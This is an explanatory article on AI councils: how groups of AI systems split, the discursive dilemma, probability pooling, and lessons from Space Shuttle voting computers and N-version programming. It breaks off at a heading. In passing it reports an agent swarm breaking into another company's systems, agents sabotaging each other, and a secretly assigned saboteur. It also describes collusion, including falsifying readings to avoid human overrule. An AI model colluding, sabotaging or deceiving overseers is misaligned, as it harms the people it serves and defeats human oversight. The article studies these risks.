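# Can disagreement split a group of AI decision-makers, and would that make it safer?

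## What an AI council is and the ways it can split

An AI council is a group of artificial intelligence (AI) systems that people set up to reach one decision together, by voting, discussion or both. For example, a council with three members, A, B and C, might work in the control centre of a regional power grid. Several high-voltage lines have failed, the others are carrying more current than they can bear for long, and the council has to decide whether to cut power to a northern district. Cutting it would leave perhaps 200,000 people without electricity for an afternoon. Keeping it on may overload the remaining lines, one after another, until a far larger area loses power. A votes to cut the power, B votes to keep it on, and C abstains and asks for a human engineer.

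The company that runs the grid is the *principal* of these systems, meaning the person or organisation they act for. Its engineers have chosen an *aggregation rule*, the procedure that turns the members' votes, judgements or probabilities into one result. Suppose the rule requires two votes out of three. If one member votes for, one votes against and one abstains, the council is in *deadlock*, meaning it cannot reach a decision under its own rule. Deadlock is one form of *split*. A council splits when its members stop acting as one, because they reach no decision, they act against each other, or some of them leave or refuse to take part.

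AI systems can also join forces without any rule or vote. A *machine coalition* is a set of AI agents that act together towards a shared end, whether or not anyone set them up to do so. Some coalitions are welcome, such as a team of agents that repairs software, but others are not. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face (Anderson, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, 2026). Disagreement among members could split a council that its builders want to keep together, but it could also split a hostile coalition that people want to break up.

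### How several systems become one group

The members are usually large language models, programs that have learned patterns from vast amounts of text and respond to requests in ordinary language. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from the American and Australian cyber-security agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, says that engineers usually build some randomness into these models. One model can therefore answer the same question differently on two occasions, and even three copies of it can disagree.

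An *AI agent* can take actions as well as answer questions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through the tools its software offers, observes the outcome and starts again. On the grid, an agent might read the alarm log, run a program that computes the flow through each line, look at the result and send a command to a switch. Several agents make up a multi-agent system once they can affect what the others do or know, even if only through a message or a file that two of them can read and write.

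The simplest way for the members to reach a joint decision is a ballot, in which each member answers alone and a rule combines the answers. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) covers several such rules: one vote each, a ranking of all the answers, up to 25 points for each member to spread over the answers, or a list of every answer that a member approves. In a discussion, the members read each other's answers and revise their own, round after round, until enough of them agree. The same paper uses thresholds for agreement of 50 per cent, 66 per cent and unanimity; in a council of three, the two lower thresholds both come to two votes. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debating models in legal reasoning, describes the trade-off between ballot and discussion as one between independence and alignment. A member that reads another's argument before voting may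 learn something, but its vote is no longer a separate check on the other member.

Some councils have a chair. In AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's "LLM Council", the members answer separately, then rank the answers without knowing which model wrote which, and a chair writes the final version. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) adapted this design for patient cases in eye medicine, with four models per council. Deadlock is unlikely because the chair can always produce an answer, but the reader sees a minority view only if the chair includes it.

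The loosest arrangement is a shared workspace with no one in charge. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* follows the AI Village, a long-running experiment in which 27 agents pursue common projects for eight hours a day. The agents share a group chat and documents, but each has its own computer and memory file. They work out much of what they do together as they go.

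### Disagreement about facts, values and instructions

B could have voted to keep the district on for quite different reasons. B may think that the lines are fine and the alarming reading comes from a broken sensor. That is a disagreement about facts, and a second sensor could settle it. Or B may accept every number that A accepts but weigh the outcomes differently, say because the district contains a hospital and B gives more weight to certain harm to its patients than to probable harm to many others. That is a disagreement about values, which more sensor data would not settle. B may also have an instruction that A lacks. If the hospital is a second principal and has told B never to interrupt its supply, the dispute is between the hospital and the grid company, and only they can resolve it.

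The vote alone doesn't show why the members disagree, and the remedy depends on the reason. More data may never bring members with different values to agree. An operator who mistakes a factual dispute for a clash of values may arrange a compromise, such as shutting off half the district, when checking the meter would have settled the question.

Members of an AI council can split over what they believe or what they want. Instructions mostly affect what members want, since they set what a member tries to bring about. In practice the causes of a split mix. Members with opposed aims have a reason to slant what they report as fact, and two members can read the same instruction differently.

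### What the group does once its members differ

The mildest outcome of disagreement is that someone's argument or vote changes the decision, but the group still acts as one and doesn't split. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) gives the example of three agents that answer a math problem with 17, 17 and 13. A majority rule would stop there and return 17. But agents often revise their answers after reading each other's reasoning, so the majority may disappear in the next round, which could make the group's decision better or worse.

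A council of three always reaches a result if every member has to vote yes or no and two votes are enough. It can deadlock only if a member abstains, the rule requires unanimity or there are more than two options. Suppose A votes to shut off the northern district, B votes to shut off an industrial zone and C votes to wait. No option has two votes. If members could vote for every option they found acceptable, and A and B both included the industrial zone, the deadlock would end without anyone changing its mind. When a vote fails, the agents in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* discuss for another round and vote again, but a failing grid may not leave time for many rounds.

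In open conflict, the members act against each other. For example, A opens the switch to the northern district and B closes it again. Members can only do this if they can act on their own, so it is more of a danger among agents in a shared workspace than among models that only submit an answer. Anderson mentions an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which agents with conflicting goals sabotaged one another.

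Finally, a member may leave or refuse. If C controls the switch, its refusal to open it amounts to a veto, but the refusal changes little if A and B can open the switch themselves. A group can also expel a member, as happened in the AI Village while the agents were building a game. On some days an agent was secretly assigned to sabotage the game by slipping a reference to an egg into the code. Such a saboteur is an *insider*, a member that lies to the group or obstructs it. Kozobarich describes how one agent, DeepSeek, mistook untidy indentation in GPT-5's code for a hidden message about eggs, and the group voted GPT-5 out. The possibility of an insider had made a formatting error look like evidence of sabotage.

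A unanimous vote can also be misleading. Suppose B doubts the sensor but sees that A and C have both voted to shut the district off, so it votes with them and keeps its doubt to itself. This is *withheld dissent*, and the resulting vote of three to nil is a *false consensus*, agreement that does not reflect the members' separate evidence or the values that people assigned to them. Members can also agree openly and all be wrong because they make *correlated errors*, mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Three copies of one model that rely on the same broken sensor are likely to make such errors.

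### Why the same split can prevent harm or cause it

Some people hope that disagreement will make a group safer, since an objection or a refusal may stop a harmful plan that needs several members. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that many promising approaches to building safe AI already depend on AI systems not cooperating. Others hope for unity, because they rely on the group for useful work and want prompt, consistent decisions. They have reason to fear that disagreement will make the group erratic or slow, or lead its members to wreck each other's work. Anderson wants some of both: agents that stay with their assigned task when a swarm pursues another, but do not defend that task so eagerly that they take extreme action or resist correction.

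Both hopes can be right about the same council. Much depends on what the members were about to do and what happens if they do nothing. Suppose the northern district stays on unless the council acts, or that an automatic relay will shut it off in five minutes unless the council overrides the relay. A deadlock then has four possible effects.

| Default without a decision | True state of the lines | What the council was about to do | Effect of the deadlock |
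|---|---|---|---|
| District stays on | Overloaded | Shut the district off | The overload spreads |
| District stays on | Sound, but a sensor is broken | Shut the district off | The district keeps its power |
| Relay shuts the district off | Overloaded | Override the relay | The wider grid survives |
| Relay shuts the district off | Sound, but a sensor is broken | Override the relay | The district goes dark for nothing |

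Staying connected and disconnecting have both contributed to blackouts on real grids, without any AI council. After the North American blackout of 2003, the Los Angeles Times, in *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, quoted an investigator, Silverstein, who thought that the failure would have remained "a local Ohio problem" if the utility had disconnected 1,500 megawatts of demand. The trouble developed over more than an hour, so a council would have had time for several rounds of discussion, but if it was still deadlocked at the end, it would have done no better than the utility. For the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, lists the disconnection of generators among many interacting causes. The first case concerns disconnecting customers and the second concerns disconnecting power stations, but together they show that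 neither disconnecting nor staying connected is the safe default everywhere.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' goals and by whether their cooperation is desirable. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, and *conflict* is such a failure among agents whose goals differ. More exactly, conflict is any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that another outcome would have made at least one agent better off and none worse off. *Collusion* is unwanted cooperation between AI systems, typically in secret and at the expense of the people they serve or a third party.

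On the grid, A and B would miscoordinate if both wanted the smallest possible outage but A shut off the north and B shut off the south without consulting each other. They would be in conflict if they served rival utilities and each kept its own customers on until the shared line failed. They would be colluding if they agreed to falsify their readings so that the engineer would not overrule them. Disagreement is useful against collusion, because a single member that refuses to go along can expose it, but it tends to contribute to miscoordination and conflict.

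In a small experiment by Hammond and colleagues, two AI models with the same goal failed to coordinate because they had learned different conventions. The models were copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, with extra training in how drivers should clear the road for an emergency vehicle. One copy learned the American practice of pulling over to the right, and the other learned the Indian practice of pulling over to the left. Either convention works if everyone follows it, but the pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. Hammond and colleagues expect such problems to recede as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which may get worse as agents become more capable, because in those cases the agents' goals conflict with what people want.

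The classification leaves out some of the ways a council can fail. For example, three members can share a goal and cooperate as intended but all trust the same broken sensor, which is not miscoordination, conflict or collusion. Hammond and colleagues treat such correlated failures separately, as one of the conditions that make multi-agent systems risky.

### Where such groups are in use in 2026

Microsoft offers a commercial product called Model Council in Researcher, the research agent of its Copilot assistant. A GPT model from OpenAI and a Claude model from Anthropic work on the same question separately, and a summary then sets out where they agree and differ. Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) reported the launch on 30 March, and customers need to be in Microsoft's early-access programme to use it. Model Council is only partly a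 council in the sense used here, because it has no aggregation rule. The user receives both full reports and decides, so a disagreement between the models cannot block anything.

Elsewhere, planned groups are still uncommon. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and judged coordination by design to be "rare" as of mid-2026. The main exception was programming, where commercial coding agents create worker agents and divide a task among them. Because the finding covers only a selection of companies, it is weak evidence about use in finance or defence more broadly. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that groups of advanced agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to military commanders, though such groups were relatively rare.

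The grid council is still hypothetical. *Grid-Agent* (2025) presents an exploratory system in which a group of agents detects and corrects violations of a grid's operating limits. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) would limit the language model to planning and explaining. Established engineering software would calculate all physical quantities, and a separate check would determine which numbers reach the operator. Even so, their system for repairing grid faults fixed only 17 of 39 test cases. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control.

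However, agents can also meet without anyone planning a council. Reid and colleagues note that assistants working for different people in the same organisation may come across each other through shared documents, calendars and code. They can then interfere with each other or go along with each other, with no rule for deciding what to do together.

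## How consistent members can form an inconsistent council

The company that runs the grid may want reasons from its council as well as a verdict, because customers and regulators will ask for them. Its engineers could have the members vote on the reasons too. Let P be the claim that the fault is real, and Q the claim that shutting off the northern district would contain it. All three members agree that a shutdown is right if both claims are true and wrong otherwise. Member A accepts both. B accepts P but rejects Q, because it expects the overload to spread by another route even if the district is shut off. C accepts Q, because it thinks a shutdown would contain a fault of this kind, but rejects P, because it thinks the sensor is broken and there is no fault.

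| | P: the fault is real | Q: a shutdown would contain it | Shut the district off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member is consistent, but in separate votes the council decides two to one that the fault is real, that a shutdown would contain it, and that there should be no shutdown. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. The members want the same thing and disagree only about facts, so a council can contradict itself without any conflict of values.

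The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager drew attention to the pattern in 1986, in courts with several judges, though *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to Vacca in 1922 and Guilbaud in 1952. In the usual court example, a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and she broke it. One judge finds both, one finds only the contract and one finds only the breach, so a majority supports each finding but only one judge holds her liable. The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, pointed out that the same thing can happen to any group that reasons about linked questions, and that the majority against the conclusion can be even larger than in the court. In their example, three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so only if the danger is serious,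 the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three vote against the sacrifice even though each claim has the support of two employees.

### Why a better voting rule does not help

The engineers might look for a better rule than majority voting, but List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet six requirements at once, though each looks modest. Three of them concern how the rule treats votes. It has to work for every combination of opinions that consistent members might hold (*universal domain*). Its result can't depend on who cast which vote (*anonymity*). It also has to treat all claims alike, so that if the same members accept two claims, the council accepts both or neither (*systematicity*).

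The remaining requirements concern the council's set of judgements. For every claim, the council accepts either the claim or its negation (*completeness*) and never both (*consistency*), and it accepts whatever follows from the claims it accepts (*deductive closure*). No rule can satisfy all six requirements once two or more members have to judge two separate claims, as well as the claim that both are true and the claim that they are not both true.

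If the rule ignores members' names and treats claims alike, it can depend only on how many members accept a claim. In the grid council, two members accept P, two accept Q, and two (B and C) accept "not both", so the council must accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, then P and Q together imply "both", which contradicts "not both". If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "both", because it has not accepted "not both". But "both" implies P, which it has not accepted.

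For larger councils with an odd number of members, the three counts stay equal if we add members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. In a council with an even number of members, half can accept "both" and half "not both". A rule that depends only on how many members accept each statement must then accept these two statements together or reject them together.

The proof does not depend on majority voting, so a two-thirds rule fails as well. The theorem shows that no rule of this kind can guarantee that a council will never contradict itself, but it does not imply that contradictions will be frequent. Mongin (2018) describes the theorem in *Judgment Aggregation* as the first of a long list of such results.

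Any two majorities in the same council share at least one member. If the council accepts two claims by majority, at least one consistent member accepts both, so the claims cannot contradict each other. But three majorities may have no member in common, and in the grid council nobody accepts P, Q and "not both" together. Nehring and Puppe turned this into a general test in 2007. Majority voting cannot produce a contradiction on a set of questions if every contradictory set of answers includes two that already contradict each other. *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (2017) finds that any logic that merely extends classical logic has the same problem.

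### The ways out and their costs

List and Pettit accept that groups reach coherent positions in practice. Groups do so by dropping one of the six requirements, and the grid council could do the same.

The council could vote only on P and Q and deduce the rest. Both claims pass, so the shutdown goes ahead although two of the three members think it should not. This premise-based vote gives up systematicity, because the council counts votes on some claims and ignores them on others. The three employees, voting this way, would approve a pay sacrifice that all of them oppose. The members must also agree on which claims are the premises, and List and Pettit find "no independent mark of priority" that would settle this. B might say that the shutdown is plainly wrong, so the council should revise its view of P or Q.

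The council could instead vote only on the shutdown. The district would then stay on, as most members think it should. But the company couldn't explain the decision to a regulator who asked which of the two claims the council rejected, because each claim had two supporters.

A large enough supermajority also works. For *k* questions, the council should accept a claim only if more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members do. Fewer than one member in *k* then dissents from any accepted claim, so even if each claim has different dissenters, they cannot add up to the whole council. At least one member therefore believes everything the council has accepted, and since that member is consistent, the accepted claims are too. The grid council has three questions, so it needs more than two-thirds, which in a group of three means everyone. No claim has that much support, so the council has no view on the fault,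 the remedy or the shutdown. With ten questions the threshold would be above 90 per cent. List and Pettit describe a group that can act only on such wide agreement as being in "suspended animation".

This escape also requires that the council can be undecided on questions where every member has an opinion. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (2014) studies groups of agents that judge arguments as accepted, rejected or undecided. A similar impossibility arises there if the group may return only a verdict that at least one member gave.

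The remaining option is to let one member decide. If the council always adopts A's judgements, it is as consistent as A, but B and C have no influence. List and Pettit suggest a milder version in which one member decides only when the votes contradict each other, and the others can appeal. The chair in Karpathy's LLM Council has a similar power.

Discussion may sometimes make all of this unnecessary. List showed in 2001 that majority voting stays consistent if an odd number of members can line up so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. The middle member is then in the majority on every claim, so the council's view is that member's view. The grid council can't line up this way in any order. With A in the middle, for instance, the only supporter of the shutdown stands between its two opponents. A discussion can be useful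 even if members still disagree afterwards, as long as they can then line up this way.

### Members who are unsure

Real members will rarely be certain about a sensor, and the engineers might hope that using probabilities instead of yes and no will avoid the inconsistency. Suppose that A gives both P and Q a probability of 0.9, while B gives each of them 0.1. Both members consider the claims independent, meaning that the truth of one has no bearing on the other, which is reasonable because the state of a sensor has little to do with the layout of the lines. A therefore gives "P and Q" a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and B gives it 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

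The simplest way to combine these opinions is *linear pooling*, which averages them with equal or unequal weights. With equal weights, the council gives each claim a probability of 0.5 and "P and Q" a probability of 0.41. If the claims were independent, the last figure would be 0.25. The council now believes in a link between the sensor and the lines that neither member believes in. Laddaga (1977) and Lehrer and Wagner (1983) found that averaging normally has this effect. With two members and two claims, the link disappears only if one member has all the weight or the two agree on the probability of one of the claims.

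Lehrer and Wagner thought such links were harmless because nobody would take an interest in them. Elkin and Pettigrew disagree in *Opinion Pooling* and show how one can lose people money. Their characters Bill and Sue give different probabilities to a biased coin landing heads and to rain today, but both think the coin and the weather are unrelated. They average their probabilities and go on treating the two as unrelated. A bet on heads with rain then has two fair prices, one from averaging their joint probabilities and another from multiplying their separate averages. A bookmaker who always picks the lower price can buy four bets from them for $947.50 in total, one on each possible outcome and each paying $1,000 if it wins. Exactly one bet will win, so Bill and Sue lose $52.50 whatever happens.

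They could avoid the loss by using the averaged joint probabilities throughout, but they would then be betting on a connection that both of them deny. How much this matters depends on why the members thought the claims were independent. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014), Dietrich and List argue that a group has no reason to preserve accidental independence, but good reason to preserve independence that reflects causal structure. The sensor and the lines are independent for causal reasons, so 0.41 is a real error. If the engineers had set the council to act at 0.4, that error would cause a shutdown.

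*Geometric pooling* multiplies probabilities, whereas linear pooling adds them. The council lists every possible case, here the four combinations of P and Q being true or false. For each case, it multiplies the members' probabilities and takes the square root (with *n* members, the *n*th root). It then scales the results so they add up to 1. In this example, all four roots are 0.09, so each combination gets 0.25 and the false link between P and Q disappears. That is partly luck, because geometric pooling, like linear pooling, doesn't always preserve independence.

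Another remedy is to pool only the basic claims and derive the others from them. Dietrich and List (2014) develop this approach, the counterpart of voting on premises, in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*. The council averages its members' probabilities for P and for Q, getting 0.5 for each. Since everyone agrees that P and Q are independent, it multiplies the two averages to get a probability of 0.25 that both are true.

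### When new evidence arrives

Now suppose an engineer runs a simulation and establishes that Q is true. Both members think P and Q are unrelated, so A should stay at 0.9 on P and B at 0.1. But the council's conclusion depends on when it learns that Q is true.

| | Linear pooling | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
| "P and Q", before the simulation | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| P, if the members learn Q and then pool | 0.50 | 0.50 |
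| P, if the council pools and then learns Q | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The 0.82 is 0.41 divided by 0.5, the usual calculation for the probability of P given Q. Under linear pooling, whoever holds the simulation result can move the council's confidence in the fault from 0.50 to 0.82 just by releasing it after the members have pooled. Dietrich and List regard this vulnerability to timed disclosure as a serious drawback. Geometric pooling avoids it, because it gives the same answer whether the members learn the result before or after they pool.

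Elkin and Pettigrew are more forgiving. They imagine two equally expert racegoers, one confident that a horse won yesterday and the other doubtful. When the newspaper reports that the horse won, the confident one should get more weight. A 1968 theorem of Raiffa's gives the exact adjustment, which multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member gave the evidence, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. In the grid council, A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and B's falls to 0.1. The new average for P is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the two orders now agree. However, this adjustment only makes sense if being right about the lines is a sign of being right about the sensor. If it isn't, the adjustment preserves the original error.

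The two methods also differ in whether the list of claims being pooled can affect the result. Under linear pooling, the council's probability for a claim depends only on the members' probabilities for that claim, so nobody can change it by adding other claims to the list. Geometric pooling lacks this protection. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two people both put the chance of a dry day at one half but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. If they pool over "rain" and "no rain", the group's probability of a dry day is one half. If they pool over "heavy rain", "light rain" and "no rain", it is slightly higher, although neither person changed an opinion. No rule that yields a single probability for each claim can have both protections and respect unanimous opinions, unless one member's opinion always becomes the group's.

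Both kinds of average may be wrong if the members have seen different things. Suppose three members each put the probability of a fault at 0.9. If they all read the same sensor, 0.9 is a sensible figure for the council. If each read a separate sensor and started with no view either way, the three readings support one another, and the council should be more confident than any of its members. For that case, Dietrich and List recommend *multiplicative pooling*, which multiplies the probabilities and rescales them without taking the root, and which here gives a figure above 0.99. The engineers therefore need to know where the members got their information before choosing a rule.

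### Whether a contradiction keeps anyone safe

The contradiction in a discursive dilemma does not by itself stop the council from acting. The district stays on if the switch responds only to the vote on the shutdown, but loses power if the switch derives the decision from the votes on P and Q. The engineers could program the switch to leave the power on whenever the council contradicts itself, since such a council has no coherent case for acting.

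Contradictions would also be a poor way to stop dangerous decisions, because they depend on how the majorities overlap, which has no particular connection with how dangerous the decision is. If all three members trust the same broken sensor, their votes are consistent and a needless shutdown goes ahead. Nor would contradictions stop a hostile coalition whose members agree about everything. Halting is also not always the safer course on a grid.

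More seriously, someone can exploit the contradiction. Suppose the council takes its questions one at a time and treats each answer as binding on later ones. If it votes on P and then on Q, both pass and it must shut the district off. If it votes on the shutdown first, the shutdown is rejected. If P comes next, it passes, and the council has to conclude that a shutdown would not contain the fault, although two members think it would. If Q comes next instead, it passes, and the council has to conclude that there is no fault. The company might then send nobody to repair the line, even though two of its three advisers believe it is failing. Whoever orders the questions can choose among these outcomes without changing anyone's vote. Fixing the order before anyone knows the members' opinions would make this harder, but someone would still have to choose the order.

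Control over the wording can be just as powerful when members differ in what they want as well as in what they believe. Elkin and Pettigrew describe Jasper and Kamal, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Ocean*. Jasper is 75 per cent sure that it is a nature documentary, and Kamal is 75 per cent sure that it is a heist film. Each scores the kind of film he expects at 3, the other kind at −5 and staying at home at 0. Each therefore expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going, so both want to go. If they average their probabilities, each kind of film gets one half, and going is worth −1 by either man's scores, so the pair should stay at home even though both want to go. They go if the question is simply "cinema or home?", but stay if someone splits it by the kind of film. Hild showed in 2001 that a group's preference can flip back and forth many times as the description becomes finer.

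This problem disappears if the members share the same values and pool their probabilities linearly. If every member then expects one option to be better than another, the group does too. A 1995 theorem by Mongin shows that no other rule that yields single probabilities guarantees this. A company that gives all its members the same scores for every outcome therefore has a reason to accept linear pooling despite the false links it creates.

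Engineers who want disagreement to stop the council can arrange it directly. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a rule that keeps the members' probabilities separate and prefers one action to another only if every member's figures favour it. For "P and Q", the council would report both 0.81 and 0.01, and it would prefer a shutdown only if both figures supported one. This rule creates no false links, and its results don't depend on when evidence arrives. However, a member who knows the rule can submit an extreme figure and make the council's range too wide to be useful. The engineers would still have to choose what happens when the council has no preference, and might refer the question to a person.

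### Whether the council has a view of its own

List and Pettit think these results reveal something about what groups are. A group that pursues a purpose has to keep its new judgements consistent with its old ones. In their example, a political party promises lower taxes in January and higher defence spending in June, each time by majority vote. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier promises limit what it can coherently say, whatever most members now prefer. To stay coherent, the party will sometimes have to hold a view that most of its members reject. List and Pettit went on to treat such bodies as *group agents*, and in a 2011 book they argued that a corporation can be fit to bear responsibility in its own right.

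An individualist can reply that the council is nothing more than its members and the procedure they adopted. Anyone who has the table of votes and knows that the council votes on premises can work out that it will shut the district off, without supposing that it has a mind. That seems right, but it doesn't refute List and Pettit's more modest point that counting the members who accept a claim isn't enough to find out what a coherent group thinks about it. Dietrich and List allow a middle position, in which members may treat the pooled opinion as a compromise that they use only when they act for the group, and otherwise keep their own opinions.

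Pooling raises a harder problem for anyone who wants to hold a group responsible for what it believed. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine a company board that is liable for an injury if its collective probability of that injury was above some threshold. With linear pooling at fixed weights, the board's liability can depend on whether the directors' opinions are updated before or after they are averaged. If the directors had the same probabilities as the grid council and the threshold were 0.6, one order would give 0.82 and make the board liable, while the other would give 0.50 and it would not be liable, even though the opinions and evidence were the same.

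Responsibility could instead fall on the people involved. The philosopher Christopher Kutz holds that intentionally participating in a group's action makes someone complicit, even if their contribution made no difference. Elkin and Pettigrew extend this idea to pooling rules, so that members who jointly accept a rule share responsibility for the opinions it produces and for what the group does because of them. On this view, Bill and Sue share responsibility for the $52.50.

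## Computers that vote and the errors they share

A council can be consistent and still be wrong. Engineers often guard against computer failure by running several computers and letting them vote. The American Space Shuttle, which was too unstable for anyone to fly without computers, is a well-documented example. Jenkins's *Advanced Vehicle Automation and Computers Aboard the Shuttle* describes how four identical machines made the same calculations in step during launch and re-entry. If one produced a different result, the other three outvoted it but couldn't switch it off. Lights and messages warned the crew, who decided whether to isolate the machine.

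NASA wanted the Shuttle to work normally after one computer failure and to get home safely after a second. A vote takes three computers, so the Shuttle needed four to have three left after the first failure. Garman (1981), a NASA software manager, points out in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* that this arrangement protected well against broken hardware, which usually affects one computer at a time, but not against a mistake in the program. All four computers ran the same program, written by IBM, so a mistake in it could bring them all down at once.

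In 1976 NASA therefore decided to load a fifth computer with a separate program written by another company, Rockwell. The astronauts could switch to this backup but could not switch back. Accounts differ on how separate it was. Jenkins writes that it had its own requirements, whereas Garman writes that both companies worked from the same requirements and in the same programming language. The worry that led to the backup was reasonable, since *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) later analysed mistakes in the primary program that had put crews' lives at risk.

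### The launch that NASA called off

On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the Shuttle's first flight was due, the backup computer failed to synchronize with the four primary computers. To be ready to take over, it had to follow the data that the primaries fetched from sensors and Mission Control. It expected each fetch at a set time. If a fetch came at any other time, the backup ignored all data on that line, so that a failing primary couldn't corrupt the backup. Some fetches were coming one cycle earlier than expected, so the backup was ignoring two of the four groups of lines that carried most of the flight data.

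The fault lay in the primaries, though engineers first suspected the backup because the primaries had run without trouble for almost 30 hours. When the first primary started up, its program had to calculate a start time for its repeating tasks. The primaries normally took the time from the top entry in a list of scheduled tasks, because four machines reading a clock would get very slightly different times and might act in different cycles. The list should have been empty when the first machine started, so that it would use its clock, but a change to the program about two years earlier had left an entry there. A later change moved that entry a little further into the future, which created a 1 in 67 chance that the program would treat the start time as already past and postpone it by one cycle.

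When NASA switched on the computers for the first flight, almost all processing ran one cycle late, and the few fetches that were on time looked early. Jenkins says instead that the primary computers started 40 milliseconds too early, but this account follows Garman, who wrote within months of the launch and traces the mismatch step by step.

Voting among the primaries could not have revealed the fault, because all four were late by the same amount and so agreed with one another. Exposing it took a differently written program. The alarm did reflect a real fault, but it is much less clear that the fault was dangerous. Garman judged that it "certainly wasn't flight critical", and without a backup to keep in step it would have done no harm. But if NASA had launched anyway, the astronauts would have flown with a backup that was missing much of its data. Halting the launch delayed it by two days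 and restored that safeguard. There is no evidence that the halt prevented an accident, and Jenkins notes that the backup never had to take over.

NASA restarted the computers that night, which cleared the mismatch, and launched on the Sunday. Analysts worked out the full cause about eight hours later. Stopping did little harm because the Shuttle was still on the ground. Garman writes that a crew in flight who saw the two programs lose synchronization would normally stay with the primary computers, because switching to the backup was irreversible.

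The dispute was over a fact, when data would arrive, and not over either program's purpose. It came partly from the diversity NASA had paid for. IBM's program ran the most urgent task first, while Rockwell's gave each task a fixed slot, and IBM had to change its program so the two could run side by side. Garman reports that people on the project still argued about whether the backup had made the Shuttle more reliable overall.

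### Do separately written programs fail separately?

NASA was relying on two teams not to make the same mistake. *N-version programming* extends this idea to several teams, who each write a program to the same specification. All the versions run together, and the system uses the majority's output. If versions fail independently, two that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on one in a million.

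*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether an object was a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

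Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which had already been through several million tests. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But on some inputs eight versions failed together. Knight and Leveson used a probability model to calculate how often more than one version should fail on the same input if the failures were independent. They found far more joint failures than the model predicted, and rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

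Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the average version failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs and the average group of three voting versions on 0.004 per cent, roughly a seventeenfold improvement. However, if versions with the same average failure rate had failed independently, a group of three would have failed on only about 0.00015 per cent of inputs, so assuming independence would have meant underestimating the risk by a factor of more than twenty.

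The programmers had not copied each other, but when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem were hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers. Some versions failed together even though their mistakes were apparently unrelated and in different parts of the code, because the same unusual inputs happened to trigger them.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They thought the student programmers had worked too casually and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes such a process, with rules to isolate the teams and requirements to make their products diverse. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions were more reliable than those in the critics' own published experiments, and that none of those experiments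 had tested independence. By their account, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test independence on 20 programs and reached the same conclusion as they had. Their reply is persuasive on the question of independence, but it leaves open how much a stricter process might reduce joint failures.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised an objection that bears directly on AI councils. He argued that a voting system fails only when a majority of the versions give the same wrong output. If they give different wrong outputs, the vote produces no result, and nobody acts on a mistake. Knight and Leveson answered that a system has also failed if it produces no output when people need one. Otherwise, a program that stopped every time would count as perfectly reliable.

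Which of them is right depends on what happens after a deadlock. Knight and Leveson's original paper mentions a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. A red signal delays passengers but is usually safe, so Joseph's definition works well there. A deadlock in the anti-missile system could let a missile through, which makes the definition a poor fit for that system.

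For the most demanding uses, more testing may not show whether programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low, because an engineer would have to wait too long to see enough joint failures.

### How much a vote can gain

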